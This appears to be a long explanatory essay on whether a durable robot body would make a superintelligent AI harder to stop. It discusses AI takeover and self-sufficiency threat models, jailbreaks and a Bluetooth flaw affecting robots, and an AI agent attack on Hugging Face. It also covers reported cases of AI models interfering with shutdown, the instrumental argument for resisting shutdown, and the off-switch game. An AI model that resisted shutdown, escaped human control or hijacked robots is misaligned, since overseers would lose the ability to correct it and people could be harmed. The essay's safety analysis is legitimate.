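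A person at a keyboard controlled the links in all the physical experiments, and the robot could pick up its spare only on a slope. Other repairs were unreliable. When the team let simpler robots fall off a 30-centimetre ledge, some put themselves back together, but in several attempts links rolled away or were out of reach. In another experiment, one robot lifted a flat arrangement of links so that they could form a tetrahedron. It succeeded in three of ten attempts after the team had finished adjusting the set-up. Common causes of failure included operator error, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi.

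Wyder and colleagues suggest that links could eventually assemble themselves even by moving at random. In their simulations, 2,000 random runs of 20 minutes each never produced a tetrahedron, which gives little reason to expect this soon. The links also have to be supplied ready-made, and the materials for each cost over $200. A robot built from them can replace a dead motor but can't make a new one, so it can repair itself only as long as somebody supplies spares.

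### Spare bodies and stored copies

It may be easier to replace a whole robot. Hindustan Times reports that a humanoid equivalent to one that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs about $50,000. A mind in a data centre could lose one robot and connect to another, much as Dennett received a second body in his story.

Losing the data centre would be much more serious. An emulated human brain needs 4,500 to 9,000 GPUs, which would cost $180 million to $360 million at a rough price of $40,000 each, and a backup could not run without them. Copying the mind would also be slow, since a network connection carrying 100 gigabits a second would take 29 to 58 hours to send all 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Later backups could include only what had changed, but that might be a lot in a brain that was constantly learning.

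People do not always back up very large files. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files. The government had no other copy because the system was too big to back up. An uploaded mind would be one and a half to three times that size.

A stored copy protects the pattern of a mind, but whether it protects the person depends on which view of identity is right. The risk from a hostile superintelligence doesn't depend on this question, because a restored copy would have the same abilities and aims whether or not it was the same individual.

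### Why shared dependencies matter more than hardness

Suppose one armoured body has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, while ten flimsy copies each have a 50% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten copies that year is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.1%. Losing every copy is therefore about ten times less likely than losing the armoured body.

The risks to real copies are rarely independent. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent copies or parts together. Let c be the chance of an event that destroys every copy, p the chance that each copy is lost if no such event occurs, and n the number of copies. The chance of losing everything is then:

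P = c + (1 − c) · pⁿ

If c is 5%, the ten copies have about a 5.1% chance of total loss, five times that of the single armoured body. The table shows the result for other numbers of copies, each with its own 50% risk.

| Copies | No common-cause failure | 1% chance of common-cause failure | 5% chance of common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 25.8% | 28.8% |
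| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Once a mind has several copies, the risks they share matter much more than how hard each copy is to break. With a 5% common-cause risk, going from ten copies to twenty makes almost no difference to the chance of total loss. Hardening all ten copies so that each faced a 10% risk instead of 50% would lower that chance only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Halving the common-cause risk would lower it to 2.6%.

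The formula assumes that nobody replaces a lost copy during the year. If someone replaced each lost copy within a week, the chance of losing all ten through separate accidents would be negligible, and almost all the remaining risk would come from a common-cause failure.

The Fukushima plant had such a failure in March 2011, when a tsunami left only one of its 13 emergency diesel generators able to supply power. Distance doesn't always prevent these failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, because they all ran the same software.

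Copies of one mind would have even more in common than those computers. A bug in the emulation software could crash them all, and an argument that misled one would probably mislead the others. They might also rely on the same company, password or chip supplier. Their owner could reduce some of these risks by using different hardware and letting the copies develop separately, but the copies might then stop wanting the same things.

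Robots that share a network have the same weakness. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a test in which engineers cut a humanoid's communications in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point and disconnecting an antenna. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. The stop is a safety feature, but a hundred robots on the same access point would presumably all stop together if it failed. The engineers could not yet calculate how often the complete system would fail dangerously. The 50% and 5% above are only illustrations, because nobody has the data to calculate real figures for a robotic mind.

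### Machines that build machines

A fixed number of copies can run out. A system that built new copies faster than accidents or enemies destroyed them would be much harder to eliminate, as long as no single event destroyed them all.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself by using one description of itself in two different ways. This avoids what seems to be an endless regress, in which the machine needs a complete description of itself, which has to contain a description of the description, and so on.

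Von Neumann's machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape of instructions describes, and a copier, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it. A controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from a tape that describes all three devices but not itself. The controller then has the copier duplicate the tape and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now repeat the process. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide, though biologists had not yet discovered this when von Neumann developed his theory.

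In von Neumann's first version, the machine floats in a store of ready-made parts and picks out the ones it needs. A real machine would need a source of parts. Closure is the share of a system's parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. A fully closed factory could collect its own raw materials and energy and use them to make enough of every kind of part it contained.

NASA examined the idea of a self-replicating factory in a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. The proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), include a chapter on building one on the Moon. NASA's *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposes a remotely controlled factory that could make a range of products, including copies of itself that could also replicate. Freitas (1981) describes a design that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". The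 idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters", according to a description quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

The study team argued that the Moon could plausibly supply the materials the factory needed. Proving that the factory could make all its own parts would be harder. Engineers would have to list every part in the design, down to the last screw, spring and wire, and show that the factory could make each one in the right quantity. The team urged NASA to start on a simple laboratory demonstration immediately and to have a factory working on the Moon early in the twenty-first century, but NASA never built the factory.

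Even a small gap in closure is a serious weakness. If each 100-ton factory takes a year to build a duplicate and can make 96% of it by mass, one factory becomes 1,024 after ten years. Each of the 1,023 new factories needs four tons of parts from Earth, or about 4,100 tons in total, half of it in the final year. Anyone who stopped the deliveries would stop the growth. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the missing 4% is a common cause shared by all 1,024 factories.

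Measuring closure by mass also makes a system look more independent than it is. The processors in a 60-kilogram robot might weigh 600 grams. A factory that made everything else would be 99% closed by mass, but it could not produce a working robot without processors from outside. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which weigh well over 100 tons each and come from only one company, ASML in the Netherlands.

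In February 2026 Musk claimed that Optimus would be the first "Von Neumann machine", meaning a machine that can build copies of itself. Existing robots do very little of what that would require. At BMW's plant, Figure's robot placed sheet metal on a fixture for other robots to weld into cars. Agility's engineers have shown their robot Digit swapping its hands for another pair, but only in the laboratory. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used its industrial robots to help build more of them for over twenty years, but electronics and many other parts come from outside suppliers. RepRap, a 3D printer that first copied its own printed parts in 2008, could make roughly half of its mechanical parts, not counting nuts and bolts. A person had to buy the rest and assemble the printer.

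Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot would be able to assemble other robots like itself. Even if he is right, assembly is only the last stage of manufacturing. Like von Neumann's machine, such a robot would depend on a store of parts, and people would still have to mine the metal, make the chips and motors, and restock the parts.

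Software needs fewer parts than a robot to copy itself. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes simplified tests of the tasks involved in an AI system copying itself across the internet. AI systems' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that they are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". A program that did succeed would not need to build a factory, but every copy would run on a computer that people had made and were supplying with electricity.

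## Whether a body makes a superintelligence more dangerous

AI depends on people for computers and electricity, and researchers disagree about how well this protects us against a superintelligence. Some think robots would remove that protection, because an AI with enough of them could do without people. Others think a body is a weakness, because we can see it and reach it. Another argument is that bodies hardly matter, because a superintelligence could get what it wanted through computer networks, money and the people it persuaded or hired.

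### Doing without people

The case for robots as the decisive step starts from an argument by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, that an AI would probably doom itself by killing everybody. Power stations need staff and spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each stage and much of the knowledge in engineers' heads. A very clever AI might work out how to do this, but it could not be sure of success without practice, which would mean running real factories.

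Such an AI would have to be self-sufficient, a condition that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient AI population, she writes, could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain its power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Later it would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect itself from rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

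Researchers at RAND came to a similar condition by trying to work out how an AI could cause human extinction, assuming that it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises their 2025 report in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
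- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people.

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these was missing. They included the last because people are numerous and widely scattered. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of us would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and the AI would have to keep acting against them after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed.

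Robots would supply that last ability and make it easier to control physical systems. Until an AI has robots, people can stop it by refusing to work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler with automated factories and weapons would need neither, and could ignore the public as some oil-rich rulers already do.

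### A body that people can see

A body looks most like a weakness when the whole mind is inside one robot. A Figure 03 robot walking at five kilometres an hour would cover about 25 kilometres before its battery ran out, so searchers would know roughly where to look. A program can send a copy of itself to another continent unseen, though a very large copy might take days to arrive.

An AI's preparations to live without people would also be hard to hide. AI Impacts points out that it would be much easier to notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid than to tell whether it was lying about its aims. Mass production of robots would be just as obvious. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, which they compare to 20 of Tesla's largest plants.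 Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. A single factory would take at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually more than two years in the West.

For now, however, a mind that capable would run in a data centre, so smashing its robot would not destroy it. Visibility is a good defence against a secret robot army, but people might not be alarmed by robots they had bought themselves. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots that good existed, companies would build the factories openly and many governments would help to pay for them.

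### Acting through other people

A dictator has one ordinary body and does very little physical work, and the same could be true of a superintelligence. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argues that an AI that had taken control could make people kill for it, either by ordering one group to attack another or by giving a few people a false reason to make weapons. It would also have no reason to hurry, because it would probably stay in control.

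People could also do physical work for an AI until robots were good enough. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee, a journalist who is much more sceptical than Cotra about robots, thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a similar arrangement in which superintelligences coach unskilled building workers by phone. Cotra thinks an AI could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work.

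AI Impacts replies that the AI would need all the people with the relevant skills to cooperate. These people live in many countries and have different loyalties, so persuading them would be much harder than persuading a small group. Lee hopes the workers with earpieces would refuse.

The more people an AI needs, the more protection their refusal to work for it would give. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running, though nobody has done a proper count. If automation reduced that number to a few thousand, an AI could try to bribe or threaten enough of them, or rely on the few who were willing. Robots could therefore make an AI more dangerous well before they replaced the last worker.

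### The robots available today

The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025 (TechNode, 2026), while its rival IDC estimated about 18,000 (Jiemian, *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*). Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000.

The counts for the first half of 2026 are higher and no more consistent:

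- 19,100, from Smart Analytics Global, in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026)
- over 22,000, from Counterpoint Research, in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*
- nearly 25,000, from IDC, in 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*
- over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to a Chinese industry alliance cited in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

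The lowest figures add up to 32,000 robots in eighteen months, and the highest to 48,000. Very few were American. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of these machines can't do much useful work, according to Denain and Rivière, and customers mainly want them for research or marketing. Smart Analytics Global says that over 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for industrial and commercial uses, but a robot that greets customers in a shop could count as commercial. Counterpoint expects services and industry to overtake entertainment and research as the main sources of demand over the next five years, which suggests they haven't yet. Even the factory robots do narrow jobs, such as loading sheet metal or nuts, while people supply the parts and make the repairs.

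Manufacturing employs more than 400 million people worldwide, which is over 8,000 for every humanoid robot, even using the highest count of humanoids. In the United States, electricity, gas and water utilities employ about 600,000 people, more than ten times the number of humanoids in the world. Factories buy about 570,000 robotic arms a year. These do far more useful work than humanoids, but an arm bolted to a factory floor cannot fetch its own parts or repair a power line.

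### If everyone stopped helping tomorrow

Suppose that tomorrow everyone stops helping a superintelligence but nobody attacks it. Power-station staff, lorry drivers, repairers and chip makers all go home. The AI runs on 4,500 GPUs, the lower estimate for emulating a human brain, and can control all 48,000 humanoid robots. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| When | What would fail | What robots would have to do |
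|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Purchases, deliveries and repair visits | Do each job themselves, wherever it needs doing |
| Hours to days | Power stations that need fuel or operators, and then the data centre's diesel generators | Run the control rooms and deliver fuel, or connect the data centre to solar panels and batteries |
| Days to weeks | Many of the robots | Recharge and repair one another from existing stocks |
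| Weeks to months | Cooling pumps, filters, transformers and storm-damaged power lines | Find each fault and fit a replacement, often in spaces designed for human hands |
| Years | GPUs, batteries, and stocks of spare parts | Mine and refine materials, and make chips, motors and batteries |

Electricity is the most urgent problem. At two kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, the data centre would need nine megawatts. Its generators would burn about 56,000 litres of diesel a day, or nearly two tanker loads, and data centres often store only enough for one to three days. Robots would have to find tankers, fill them and drive them to the site within days.

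Solar power would remove the need for fuel. But panels average only about a fifth of their rated output, so the AI would need about 45 megawatts of them, or 90,000 large panels. To run through a twelve-hour night, it would also need 108 megawatt-hours of storage, as much as the batteries of 47,000 Figure 03 robots hold. Taking over an existing solar farm would be much easier than building one, and a smaller or slower AI could run on far less power.

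The robots would also soon need repairs. Even if they already met the Beijing city government's 2028 target of 2,000 hours between failures, 48,000 of them working continuously would have 24 breakdowns every hour. Without repairs, only about 600 would still be working after a year.

AI Impacts stresses the difficulty of replacing chips, but a chip shortage would take much longer to become critical. If the AI could collect 100,000 GPUs from abandoned data centres, and they failed at random after six years on average, 4,500 would still work after nearly 19 years. One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it missed obvious partial solutions like this. The complaint is fair about chips, but spare GPUs would not help an AI that lost power in the first week.

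With today's robots, an AI that had made no preparations would probably shut down within days. One that had already secured a solar farm, a stock of parts and robots able to do repairs might last for years, though it could not grow without factories. Its robots would also be easy to find, because they would be driving tankers and repairing power lines in the open, and people who had left the AI alone could change their minds and stop them.

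This scenario supports the claim that robots matter for independence, but it is an unfair test of the claim that an AI could rely on people, because it assumes that nobody will cooperate. A superintelligence would first try to win some people back. Getting every power-station worker, driver and engineer in the world to refuse at the same moment would be extraordinarily difficult, and a partial strike might leave the AI with all the help it needed.

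### How fast robots could build robots

The result would be different if robots could do all the work of making more robots. Researchers at Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth that might follow. Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without them, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. In the first phase, an AI would still need people's cooperation.

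Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate the speed of growth once machines can do all the work. He starts from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. From these he works out how fast the whole economy could expand if it put its output into more machines, including robots to replace the workers. The basic idea fits in one line:

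T = 0.69 / (s · r)

T is the number of years the machines take to double in number. Their yearly output, after making up for wear, is r, measured as a share of the existing stock, and s is the share of that output that goes into building more machines. If r is 0.83 and all the output goes into new machines, the stock doubles in ten months. If half does, it takes 20 months, which matches Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. If 3% does, it takes about 28 years. Binder's full calculation also requires steel, electricity, machine tools and everything else to grow in the right proportions.

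He concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. We now consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them, but robots would remove that limit.

The first few years would be slower, because very few automated factories exist. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year. Without fossil fuels, the economy would double closer to every two years than every year. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so it doesn't support the case for weekly doubling that Davidson and MacAskill discuss.

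Binder also assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work people do, and that such an AI could control machines well enough to replace manual workers. To support the second assumption, he cites remote-controlled machines, which have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and built structures under the sea. They show that a skilled operator can do a lot with simple hardware. But people chose the tasks and repaired the equipment, so these examples don't show that robots could run an economy unaided.

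Denain and Rivière avoid this assumption by asking how many robots people could build if demand suddenly soared at the end of 2027. The first parts to run short would be reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world now makes enough suitable reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them were used for humanoids. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They leave out the help that robots could give in building other robots, which would speed up production later.

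If AI systems depend on 30 million people, which is within the range of Cotra's guess, about 8.6 million equally capable robots could replace them. This assumes that each robot works 20 hours every day, as many hours as three and a half people on a 40-hour week. Factories running at the upper end of Denain and Rivière's plausible range could make that many robots in about a year. Manufacturing capacity is therefore a weaker safeguard than the current number of robots suggests, though how much weaker depends largely on what the robots can do.

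Cotra and Lee disagree sharply on that point. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He thinks robots' hands, batteries and reliability are far from good enough. Even if the hardware improved, he expects companies to find it cheaper to pair specialised machines with a person who brings the parts and fixes breakdowns. He also sees unwritten knowledge as an obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind.

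Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their software, which is improving quickly. She expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable, and expects capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error. Neither of them has measured how much of the work machines already do, and Cotra says she would like someone to map it.

Binder and Lee both consider an economy in which machines do nearly everything, but they draw different lessons from it. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is a good reason to expect rapid growth. But an AI that still needed people for one task in 20 would stop working without them, however many factories it had.

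### Risks from robots already in use

Robots can cause harm long before they can replace us. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks from AI with a physical body into four classes. Physical risks include deliberate attacks and accidents, such as a robot putting a full glass of milk on a sloping table. Informational risks include false answers and spying, since a robot can carry its cameras from room to room. Economic risks include lost jobs and the concentration of wealth and power among robot owners. Social risks include discrimination, unhealthy attachments to machines, and confusion over who is to blame when a robot surgeon removes a healthy organ.

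Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of these risks extend those of AI without a body, but an embodied system can also physically injure people. They argue that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars are inadequate for machines that learn and act on their own, and they recommend compulsory testing and clearer liability rules.

Robots controlled by language models can also be easy to mislead. Users can jailbreak them, or trick them into breaking their own rules, as they sometimes do with chatbots. In 2024 Alexander Robey, who co-wrote the policy paper, and other colleagues tested a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog, and got all three to accept harmful instructions. Perlo and colleagues warn that newer models, which turn images and words directly into movements, might also respond dangerously to a scene that an attacker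 has arranged.

Other attacks bypass the language model. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including humanoids. It let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Unitree is one of the two biggest humanoid makers, so a single flaw could affect a large share of the world's humanoids.

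These findings show that an attacker doesn't have to build a robot to control it. A superintelligence would probably be better than people at finding such flaws, so it might take over a fleet of robots without owning a factory. But in these tests people attacked today's robots, so the results aren't evidence about whether an AI would want to do the same. Taking over robots also wouldn't make them more capable. If they couldn't repair an electrical transformer, an AI that controlled thousands of them would still depend on people.

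## Why a machine might resist being switched off, and what could stop it

A robot that lets people switch it off is not much of a threat, however durable its body is. The fear of an indestructible superintelligence therefore depends partly on whether it would have a motive to resist. An upload might resist out of a human fear of death. If Anna was afraid of dying, an accurate copy of her would be too, at least until it got used to having backups. An AI that was never human would not inherit that fear, so the claim that it would resist needs a different argument.

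### Staying switched on as an instrumental goal

Omohundro (2008) predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources, keep their goals from being changed and protect themselves from harm, even if their goals were harmless. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they follow from pursuing a goal, not from instinct. A system usually has to be running to achieve its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to explain why even a robot that only has to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

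Staying in operation is an instrumental goal, one that helps with almost any other aim. Nick Bostrom defended a general version of this idea, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* calls the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that a few goals are useful for nearly every final goal, so advanced AIs with very different final goals would still pursue those few.

The argument assumes that the system has an aim that takes time to achieve, understands that a shutdown would get in the way, has some means of preventing it, and expects resisting to serve the aim better than complying. A coffee-fetching robot that had to barricade the kitchen to stay on might get the coffee sooner by letting its owner restart it. The argument also assumes that the aim leaves out the owner's wishes. A robot told to fetch coffee unless somebody says stop would have no reason to ignore that command,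 though it might have a reason to prevent anyone from giving it. Omohundro claimed only that the drives would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and he also discussed exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

Critics doubt that a system would pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a research group at Utrecht University, objects to the assumption that a machine's goal will always justify the means. On that assumption, a computer built to win at chess would threaten anything in its way, including people. Real chess programs don't do this, because they choose only among chess moves. People with strong ambitions accept limits on how they pursue them, and designers don't have to build a machine that accepts none.

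This is a good answer to the claim that every advanced AI must fight to survive, but a weaker one to the claim that some would resist shutdown when resisting was easy. An AI agent halfway through a long task might be able to avoid a shutdown by changing one line in a file, and a very mild preference for finishing the task would be enough to make it do so. In laboratory experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though it is unclear how much this was due to a general tendency and how much to the particular tasks and instructions.

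A durable body would make it easier for a machine to resist being switched off, so a weaker motive would be enough, though the body would not itself give the machine a motive to stay on.

### The off-switch game

Whether a machine would leave its off switch alone depends on what it expects people to do with the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of one robot and one human. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or press the switch.

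Suppose a household robot is considering cutting down a tree in its owner's garden. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would be glad, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that she would be upset, which is worth −10. If she always judges correctly, its three choices are worth:

- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

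Letting her decide is best because she allows the action only when it is good. If she presses the switch, the robot learns that it was about to make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the robot being able to learn something about what the owner wants from whether it is switched off. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of what the owner wanted, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act at once.

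Real people make mistakes. Suppose the owner chooses wrongly at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. She then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so letting her decide is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot expects to serve her better by acting without asking her, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

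The robot would also be wrong 40% of the time if it acted on its own, and this match follows from the payoffs. Let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good, and assume it is at least 50%. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, where e is the robot's estimate of how likely the human is to be wrong. The robot therefore prefers to defer only when e is less than 1 − p, its own chance of being wrong if it acts.

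| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting unasked | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot acts unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

A very confident robot therefore gains almost nothing by asking, and asking is worthwhile only if the human's decisions are almost perfect. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The worry is that a superintelligence might see every adult as a toddler, and might be right about most subjects. People could still know more than the machine about what they want, which is the question in the game. A machine can know far more botany than the owner without knowing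 whether she likes the tree. But that advantage would shrink as the machine learned more about her.

A single error rate is a simplification, because in the paper people are less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. With one setting of the paper's formula, a person chooses wrongly 45% of the time when the stake is 1 and 12% of the time when it is 10. If people really behave like this, they are most reliable in high-stakes decisions about the switch. But a superintelligence might propose plans too complicated for anyone to evaluate, and people could then make the most errors when the stakes were highest.

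Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot permanently unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with too little confidence is ineffective and one with too much is difficult to correct. They also found that the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people's rationality is limited, a machine needs some uncertainty about their preferences before it will leave the switch alone, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

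A more basic limit of the game is that its robot wants what the human wants and is unsure only what that is. If training had given an AI some other aim, it could infer from the human reaching for the switch that she disagreed, but not that it was mistaken. An upload like Anna would be in the same position. She already knows what she wants, so if her hardware's owner reached for the switch, she would learn something about the owner but nothing about her own aims. The robot in the game also has no way to learn what the human prefers except from whether she switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn her preferences from that source and then decide for itself.

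In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to build the willingness to shut down directly into a machine's goals. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's team could achieve was a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. That is better than a robot that acts to keep itself running, but a slight extra incentive would be enough to make an indifferent robot choose either option.

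### Six ways to be hard to unplug

A system can be hard to shut down even if it has no preference for staying on. Officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could unplug an AI that became too dangerous, and in *Can't we just unplug it?* he describes six properties that would make this harder: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. He thinks enough of any one of them could make a system very hard to unplug. A durable body would strengthen some of these properties and weaken others.

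A tough body adds most obviously to robustness, because it keeps working after a blow or a fire that would stop a weaker one. But if the mind exists only in that body, destroying the body destroys the mind. Software engineers try to avoid any single part whose failure would stop the whole system, and they plan for somebody pulling the power supply out of a machine. Several ordinary copies would likewise usually protect a mind better than one tough body, unless one event can destroy them all.

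A durable body also helps with defence, since armour protects the machine and strong robots could keep people away from a switch or a data centre. But most of the defences on Sourbut's list, such as hacking, propaganda and legal protection, don't need a body. He considers chemical and biological weapons perhaps the most direct way for a hostile AI to gain massive destructive power. An upload might have an especially strong legal defence. If a court ruled that it was Anna, switching it off might count as killing her, however fragile its robot body was.

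People who depend on a system would lose something valuable if it stopped, so they have a reason to prevent the shutdown. Sourbut asks who the "we" that wants to unplug it would be. A robot's durability matters little here, except that it gives the robot more time to make itself indispensable. Its appearance could matter much more. Sourbut expects the first resistance to unplugging AI to come as much from emotional dependence and misplaced concern for its welfare as from economic need, so he thinks it is risky to let people see AI systems as pets, friends or partners. A widower would find it very hard to switch off a robot that looked and spoke like his wife, and his concern for its welfare would be justified if it ran a conscious upload of her.

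Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants to bar humanoid robots from encouraging emotional dependence. The robots would have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they were on, and users could turn off their emotional mode with one touch. Turning off that mode might make it easier to switch off the whole robot.

A body adds almost nothing to a system's rapidity, its ability to gain power or do harm before people can react. Motors and factories are slow compared with software, and armour would make a robot slower still.

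Imperceptibility means that people might fail to notice a system's growing power or its harmful aims. A body makes growing power easier to notice, because robots and the factories that build them are in plain view, but it doesn't reveal the system's aims. A robot carrying shopping looks the same whatever it is planning, and Sourbut points out that watching a system's behaviour can't guarantee anything about it unless we also understand how it works inside.

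Even after a system has done harm, people can take time to notice. OpenAI's agents probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI did not discover this until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Sourbut singles out expansionism because it often produces the other five and is especially hard to fight. People can usually stop something that copies itself only by protecting the resources it needs or waiting for those resources to run out. Needing a body makes this kind of growth harder, because somebody has to make the parts for every new robot.

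Developers have commercial reasons to make their systems fast, robust and widely used. Sourbut expects the other three properties to come mainly from the AI itself, or from mistakes and malice. A system could therefore become very hard to switch off long before it had any goal of staying on.

### Stopping the body

Engineers have a lot of experience with stopping dangerous machines. The international standard for machines' electrical equipment defines three kinds of stop:

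- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, category 0 works very well. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* cites a standard Siemens design in which pressing a button opens two heavy-duty switches, cutting power to the motors. The design's estimated rate of dangerous failure is 7.35 per billion hours, or about one every 15,500 years of operation.

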